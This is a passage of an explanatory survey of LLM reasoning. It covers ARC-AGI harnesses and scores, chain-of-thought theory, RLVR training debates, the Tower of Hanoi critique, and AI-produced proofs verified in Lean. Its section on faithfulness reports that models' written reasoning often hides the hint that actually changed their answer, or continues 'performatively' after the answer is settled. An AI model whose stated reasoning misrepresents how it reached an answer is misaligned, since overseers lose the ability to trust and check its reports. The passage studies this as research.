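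In Schema, the model writes its theory of a game as a program that predicts the next screen. The harness runs the program against every move so far and reports wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct it. The model can then search for a winning sequence inside the program without spending any actions. During play, the harness stops at the first surprise. Zeng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest public games:

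| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| complete | 72.9% |
| no checking of the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| no search inside the program | 59.2% |
| theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| no stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

In LS20, the version that did not stop treated refuelling stations as reusable. It made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. On level 5, planning inside the program cut the number of actions from 233 to 65.

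ARC Prize describes something similar in GPT-6 Astra, which had no such harness. Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's description comes from reading Astra's output, so it does not prove that the shorthand caused the success. That explanation is plausible, though, because a different model in the Schema experiment did worse when it had to record its theory in prose.

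### A new step or further training?

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that scaling up pretraining failed on ARC and that reasoning at test time, while the model is answering, was a new step. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and that even those of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose only when models such as o3 began to work through a new puzzle before answering. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs".

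On the other reading, developers trained the same line of models further, mostly by adding reinforcement learning to pretrained LLMs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The ARC Prize Foundation's own account partly supports continuity. It says that reasoning models automate a field only when the base model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. It also describes chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps, as an external technique for GPT-3 that companies later built into their models.

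These readings conflict less than they seem to. ARC is good evidence that scaling up pretraining was not enough by itself, but it gives little reason to think pretraining was unnecessary. In the terms used earlier, reasoning brought a *jump in capability* on these tests. Whether it was also a *new method* depends on how we classify reinforcement learning applied to a pretrained model.

A less flattering explanation is that companies raised the scores by training heavily on similar puzzles, which Chollet calls buying skill. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like ARC's, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3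 as green and 6 as magenta. These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

For that reason, the designers made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones, which makes practice on similar games less useful. A company could still train on a huge variety of games, though, and OpenAI has not published Astra's training data. Astra's results show that it can handle games it has not seen, but not how much experience it needed to do so, which is half of Chollet's definition.

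Results from several much smaller systems help distinguish between these explanations. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, far above GPT-4o's 5% on a different set, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which trains a network on a single puzzle at a time, reached 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. By December 2026, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

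So Chollet was too pessimistic about deep learning in 2019. Ordinary gradient descent could solve many of the original puzzles without language or enormous scale, if the network was allowed to learn from each new puzzle. This supports the view that what earlier systems lacked was adaptation at test time. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general ability, because Vakde's transformer can do nothing except ARC puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI entry in a July 2025 preview of the ARC-AGI-3 games was also a specialized system, a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58%. Eight months later, leading LLMs scored below 1% on the full set of games.

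Neural networks weren't strictly necessary either. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic solver that searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which shows that the symbolic and neural systems solve partly different puzzles. But 13% is far below the scores of late 2026, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

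*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the competition system that is the most relevant comparison for LLMs. The system runs a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, and does not train any weights on the test games. Its agents try short sequences of actions and save what they learn in files, including confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's. A pretrained model can thus learn a new game from its context and its own notes, which extends the in-context learning of GPT-3 to problems that take hundreds of steps. However, Frieder designed the system for these tests, and some versions used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices rather than any single component.

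Chollet's recent statements are more favourable to LLMs than his reputation suggests. After studying Astra's reasoning in September 2026, he described its symbolic modelling of unfamiliar games as genuinely new behaviour, according to the software company Beam AI. He declined to call the model artificial general intelligence because the public evidence consisted only of benchmark scores. His caution is consistent with the 2019 paper, which warned that success on ARC might not carry over to other tasks.

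That autumn, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted a harsher remark, Chollet's claim that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet said this in a June 2024 interview, before the first reasoning models came out, so he was not judging o3 or Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas as well as work out rules that someone else has written.

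## Step-by-step reasoning

The reasoning models that raised scores on ARC write a long chain of thought before they answer. People use the word "reasoning" in several ways, but tests can check three things: whether the steps are valid, whether the answer depends on a problem's logical structure rather than its wording, and whether the method still works on problems longer than the examples. Apple's test with the irrelevant detail about kiwis checked the second, and the experiments below mostly check the first and third.

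### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the method widely known in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took ordinary prompts containing eight example questions with answers, and added the working to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new one also included the steps: the cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The test question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with the ordinary prompt, but with the new one it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

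The effect on GSM8K, the collection of school word problems, depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The best earlier system, which had been fine-tuned for the task, scored 55%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. On problems that need only one operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with either prompt, so writing out the steps helped only on problems that needed more than one.

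Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound logic in all but one or two. They also tested whether the method worked on problems longer than the examples. They asked for the last letter of each word in a name and gave examples with only two-word names. When it wrote out its steps, the largest PaLM model was right on nearly all two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Without written steps, it failed on the longer names. The researchers left open whether the network was "reasoning".

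Wang Ling and co-workers had already trained a network in 2017 to explain its solutions to mathematics problems. The 2022 work showed that a large pretrained model could do this from eight examples, with no change to its weights.

### Why written steps add computation

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below. A network with 60 layers can carry out about 60 dependent stages of computation before it outputs a token, however hard the question is.

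This is enough for some long problems. Suppose a coin starts heads up and a prompt lists 1,000 people who each either flip it or leave it alone. The network can tell whether the coin ends heads up by counting all the flips at once and checking whether the total is even, without following the coin from person to person. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for finding the final order of five cups after a list of 1,000 rearrangements, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that no network of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length.

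The task becomes easy if the model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement. Every new token starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can read the latest order from the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without written steps, a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of AND, OR and NOT gates. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, provided that the transformer's internal representations grow slightly with the length of the input.

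They also trained small transformers on rearrangements, repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits. Shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out their steps, but without those steps the networks needed many layers or failed altogether.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that a chain of thought adds little to the range of problems a transformer can solve if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds a lot if it grows in proportion to the input. In their account, each written token works like the state that a recurrent network carries forward. Transformers were designed without recurrence so that they could process a whole text in parallel during training, and a chain of thought brings recurrence back when the model answers.

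These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't imply that any extra text will help. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA replace the working before its answer with a row of dots, its GSM8K score stayed at 6.4%. The theory suggests this is because the dots give the network more positions to compute with but, being identical, carry no intermediate results back to the bottom layer. LaMDA also gained nothing from writing the explanation after the answer, scoring 6.1%.

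### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

A prompted model imitates the working in its examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, instead rewards whatever working leads to a correct answer. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, so researchers learned much of what they know from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek-AI described its method. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model and trained on no human-written solutions during this stage. One round of training works like this:

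1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one, or runs the code that the model wrote on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. There is a further reward for keeping to the required format.
3. The training program works out how far each solution's reward lies above or below the group's average.
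4. Gradient descent makes the tokens of the above-average solutions more likely and those of the others less likely.

The quantity in the third step is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we ignore the reward for format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. The program checks only the final answer, so every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, including those in steps that contributed nothing.

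On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average of the human competitors. The solutions also became much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". These changes depended partly on the developers' settings. After 8,200 steps, the developers doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

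R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI first fine-tuned on thousands of more readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward lowered performance slightly.

### Does RLVR add ability?

R1-Zero's gain could have two sources. RLVR may have taught the model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already write. The usual way to tell these apart is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

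pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99%. If a base model solves as many problems as its RLVR-trained version when both get many attempts, the training has probably made the model more reliable without expanding the set of problems it can solve.

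In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

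Training can raise a model's average accuracy while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. If training favours a style of solution that works only on the first, it might raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt would then rise from 6% to 45%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

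With hundreds of attempts, a model may guess the right number despite faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had answered correctly. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

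The researchers also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote. Distillation raised pass@k well above the base model's level, even for large k. So small models could learn new ways of solving problems, but they had not learned them in the study's RLVR runs.

NVIDIA replied that researchers had stopped training too early. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the company's earlier method, ProRL, expanded what models could solve by running reinforcement learning for many more steps. It also reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance stagnated or declined. ProRL is evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could solve, but not that longer training keeps adding to what it can solve.

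The advantage formula explains part of the difficulty. If all 16 solutions fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model would have to learn from these problems to extend the range it can solve. They tested a remedy on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems that the student solved very rarely or never, and reinforcement learning followed. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. A few dozen examples were enough to extend the models' range, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

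*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a more favourable view of RLVR, arguing that it creates new abilities by making simpler ones more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 12% of the time, which is effectively a new ability for users even though none of the individual steps is new.

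*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what RLVR changes. On 120 AIME problems, a base model with 4 billion weights scored 10.0% and its RLVR-trained version scored 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of all tokens.

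| How the solution was written | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the models differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and a single opening word recovered about a third. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so borrowing a few tokens preserved some of the variety that training had removed. Inserting words such as "wait" by fixed rules did not work as well.

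This suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the steps but often chose the wrong one. Still, 4% of a typical solution is about 250 tokens, and each affects all the text after it. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 will also play much better, but that doesn't show that the player already knew those moves.

If the base model supplies most of the steps, it must have learned them from text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and co-workers estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics questions, they rarely did, and instead showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. A document that influenced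 the answer to one mathematics question also tended to influence answers to others that required the same method. The models seem to have learned procedures from the text as well as answers, as we would expect if the base model supplies most of the steps.

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies can afford. On the whole, they show that ordinary RLVR at this scale mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but they don't rule out that RLVR can do more. The mathematical proofs of 2026 can't have been copied from pretraining text, though many of their individual steps may have had precedents in it.

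### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known criticism of reasoning models came from Apple, where some of the GSM-Symbolic researchers tested the models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The number of moves grows very quickly. Before moving the largest of n discs, the player has to move the other n − 1 to the spare peg. The largest disc then takes one move, and the other n − 1 have to move again to end up on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

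M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. In general, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and then fell to about zero. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

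The study also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and both failed on the hardest. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, even when the ordinary versions were allowed enough attempts to use as many tokens. This is some evidence against the view that reasoning models only find more quickly the solutions that ordinary models would find through repeated attempts.

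*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a solution going wrong. A small model without reasoning training had to move seven discs, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. After 63 moves, the number needed for six discs, its output stated that the task was finished.

Critics objected that the test measured the length of the output. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and even at five tokens a move, the list would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead had to write a program that prints the moves for 15 discs. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty here, because each move follows from a simple rule.

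In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the tests with more than 12 discs. They replied that the collapse begins far below the limit, since eight discs take only 255 moves and the first mistake typically comes after about 40. They also objected that the programs are weak evidence, because the puzzle is a textbook exercise and the models have probably seen its solution many times.

An early first mistake rules out a lack of space as the cause, but occasional slips would also produce one. A model that gets 99% of moves right will on average make its first mistake at about move 100, and it will complete all 255 moves only 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed 77% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. The collapse still occurred, but a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

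Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, which is harder to explain. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the same 1,023 moves as the one for ten, because the player first has to move the top ten discs to the same peg. A person following the rule would find the first 50 moves equally easy in both cases. Claude apparently did not apply the same procedure to puzzles of different sizes.

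Another objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds only three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had originally marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases. The revised version of the paper covers only smaller puzzles. Most models failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models' success depended partly on how familiar a puzzle was, as it did in the experiments with unusual ciphers and number bases.

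All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones keep track of long sequences much better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved ARC-AGI-3 games that take hundreds of actions. The tests differ somewhat, because a model playing a game sees the result of every action, while the models Apple tested had to write the whole list of moves without feedback. Still, the newer result shows that the 2025 collapse was not a general limit on how many steps an LLM can manage.

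### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

Some evidence for reasoning comes from reading the steps a model writes, so it matters whether those steps helped produce the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps. If the information instead goes directly from the prompt to the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps may be only a plausible story.

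A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the model then switches to B and its written reasoning gives other reasons for B without mentioning the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Miles Turpin and co-workers found in 2023 that models frequently do this, and Yanda Chen and co-workers found the same in 2025.

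Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the steps, rephrasing them, and replacing them with meaningless tokens. If inserting a mistake or deleting the content doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not need the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reviews a 2026 study that calls some reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

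RLVR does little to prevent this, since it rewards only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the text can fail. The steps may be clear and correct but have no effect on the answer, or the answer may depend on steps too vague to check. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to prevent either failure. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

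Several studies from 2025 found that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it. The theory of fixed depth predicts this. A model can answer an easy question in one pass through its layers, so the text it writes beforehand need not affect the answer. But to track five cups through 1,000 rearrangements, it has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. Even then, the model may not use the words with their ordinary meaning. One of the papers reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", more like rough working than an explanation.

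Researchers are also starting to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks both as a model answers questions, and reports that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how content moves through the layers, not in any single layer.

When a model's written steps don't reflect how it reached its answer, it may still have reasoned its way there internally. People also often misreport why they chose something. But because the written steps can be unfaithful, a well-argued solution is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, and success on new and longer problems is better evidence.

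### Extension or replacement?

One argument that reasoning models extend the LLM approach is that RLVR depends on pretraining. A network with random weights would practically never produce a correct solution to an AIME problem, so every advantage would be zero and training would never begin. Pretraining supplies the first successes and, if Zhang's experiment is typical, most of the individual steps. The network is still a transformer that writes one token at a time. RLVR also builds on older work. It belongs to a family of training methods that goes back to 1992, and DeepMind used deep reinforcement learning to master Atari games and Go before GPT-1 existed.

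On the opposite reading, RLVR replaces the earlier approach's central idea of learning by predicting what people had written. Training on human text rewards a model for repeating a common mistake when it is the likely continuation, whereas training against a checker rewards only the right answer, so human performance no longer sets the standard. The model also produces its own training material. Developers can improve results further by letting a model write more, which the scaling laws for pretraining do not cover. If reinforcement learning keeps growing, pretraining might become just a way to choose good starting weights, much as it was for Hinton's networks in 2006.

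The evidence so far fits the extension view better as a description of how the models work, because nobody has trained a comparable general-purpose reasoning model without pretraining on text. But the replacement view identifies a real change in what the models learn from. That change also means critics who doubted that predicting text would be enough were partly right, although the systems that overcame many of the failures they pointed to are still LLMs. The replacement view would be much stronger if a long training run without a teacher model produced a model that solved many problems its base model still failed after thousands of attempts.

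## New results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are the cleanest test of whether LLMs can produce knowledge that was not in their training text. Unlike the answers to ordinary test questions, the solution to an open problem can't leak into the training data, unless someone solved it long ago and the solution was forgotten. LLMs passed this test many times in 2026. There is still dispute about how new the ideas in these solutions are, and how much the models relied on people and other software.

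The least demanding kind of new result combines known methods in a way nobody had tried. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*). A more original proof introduces new techniques. The rarest kind of result introduces a new concept that changes what people study, as the concept of a group did for the theory of equations.

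### How Lean checks a proof

A long proof can contain a gap that takes experts months to find. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several readers had found problems in the proof with help from AI models.

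Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One simple example is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof can therefore assume that a = r + r and b = s + s, and it has to supply a number t for which a + b = t + t. It uses t = r + s. To show that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s), the proof cites library theorems that allow the terms of a sum to be regrouped and reordered. Those theorems have proofs of their own, which ultimately depend on definitions and a few axioms. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. It would reject a proof that used t = r + s + 1.

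This makes a Lean proof much stronger evidence than a written chain of thought, which may be fluent and wrong. But the kernel checks only that the proof fits the formal statement. If someone had defined the zeta function as the number 1, a theorem about its zeros would be trivial. Eight days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four:

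| Possible fault | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't express the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code has errors | dozens of people compiled it successfully |
| The code proves some other statement | two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

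Some kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two of the checkers therefore come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Aaronson also points out that, as of 20 November, nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

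A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper accompanying it is correct. Torres reports on a study of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In that study, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Aaronson's simplified version, the number of primes up to n is about what one would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error of roughly √n at most. For n = 1,000,000, this estimate is about 78,630 and the actual count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000. The hard part is proving such a bound for every n. Riemann linked the error to the points where the zeta function equals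 zero. Under the hypothesis, all of these points, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Claude failed, but it found a different result in number theory during the attempt. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, succeeded with Claude that autumn. The two had been working on mathematics together for months, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs only from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related argument, to 16 November.

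Alpöge describes the proof as descended from Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. The method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Repeated zeros can be detected from a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method does not carry over directly.

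Alpöge saw how two ideas might work together in a simplified problem and guided the work to a similar situation for whole numbers. There, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift took the place of one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

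*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into three steps:

1. Chains of theta lifts, together with several existing theories from number theory, give an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes. The bound holds throughout certain long ranges.
2. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would break this bound, so there are none.
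3. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

The last two steps use well-understood techniques, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the first.

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no human-readable paper. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported the same day that every file compiled (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

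On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also made a more readable version of 300,000 lines. The 76,000-line version passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. The original's length is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof needs.

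### Results from a single prompt

The results OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* needed much less human help. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI put the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them.

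The best-known result is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs excluded only a sliver of the possible region, and the sliver narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new result limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹². OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so it probably took far more than three hours of computation.

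The October results show what a model can do with little guidance, but they are the successes from a long list, and a model may succeed on the famous problems that happen to suit it. An expert guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that proof is not open to the same objection about selection. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

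Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples that disprove conjectures. Most of the others were general proofs. One might have expected AI to do best at finding counterexamples, because a fast computer can try many candidates.

The October release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, so the problems weren't all obscure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The closest precedent djbinder can find is what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

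### Marcus and the comparison with Deep Blue

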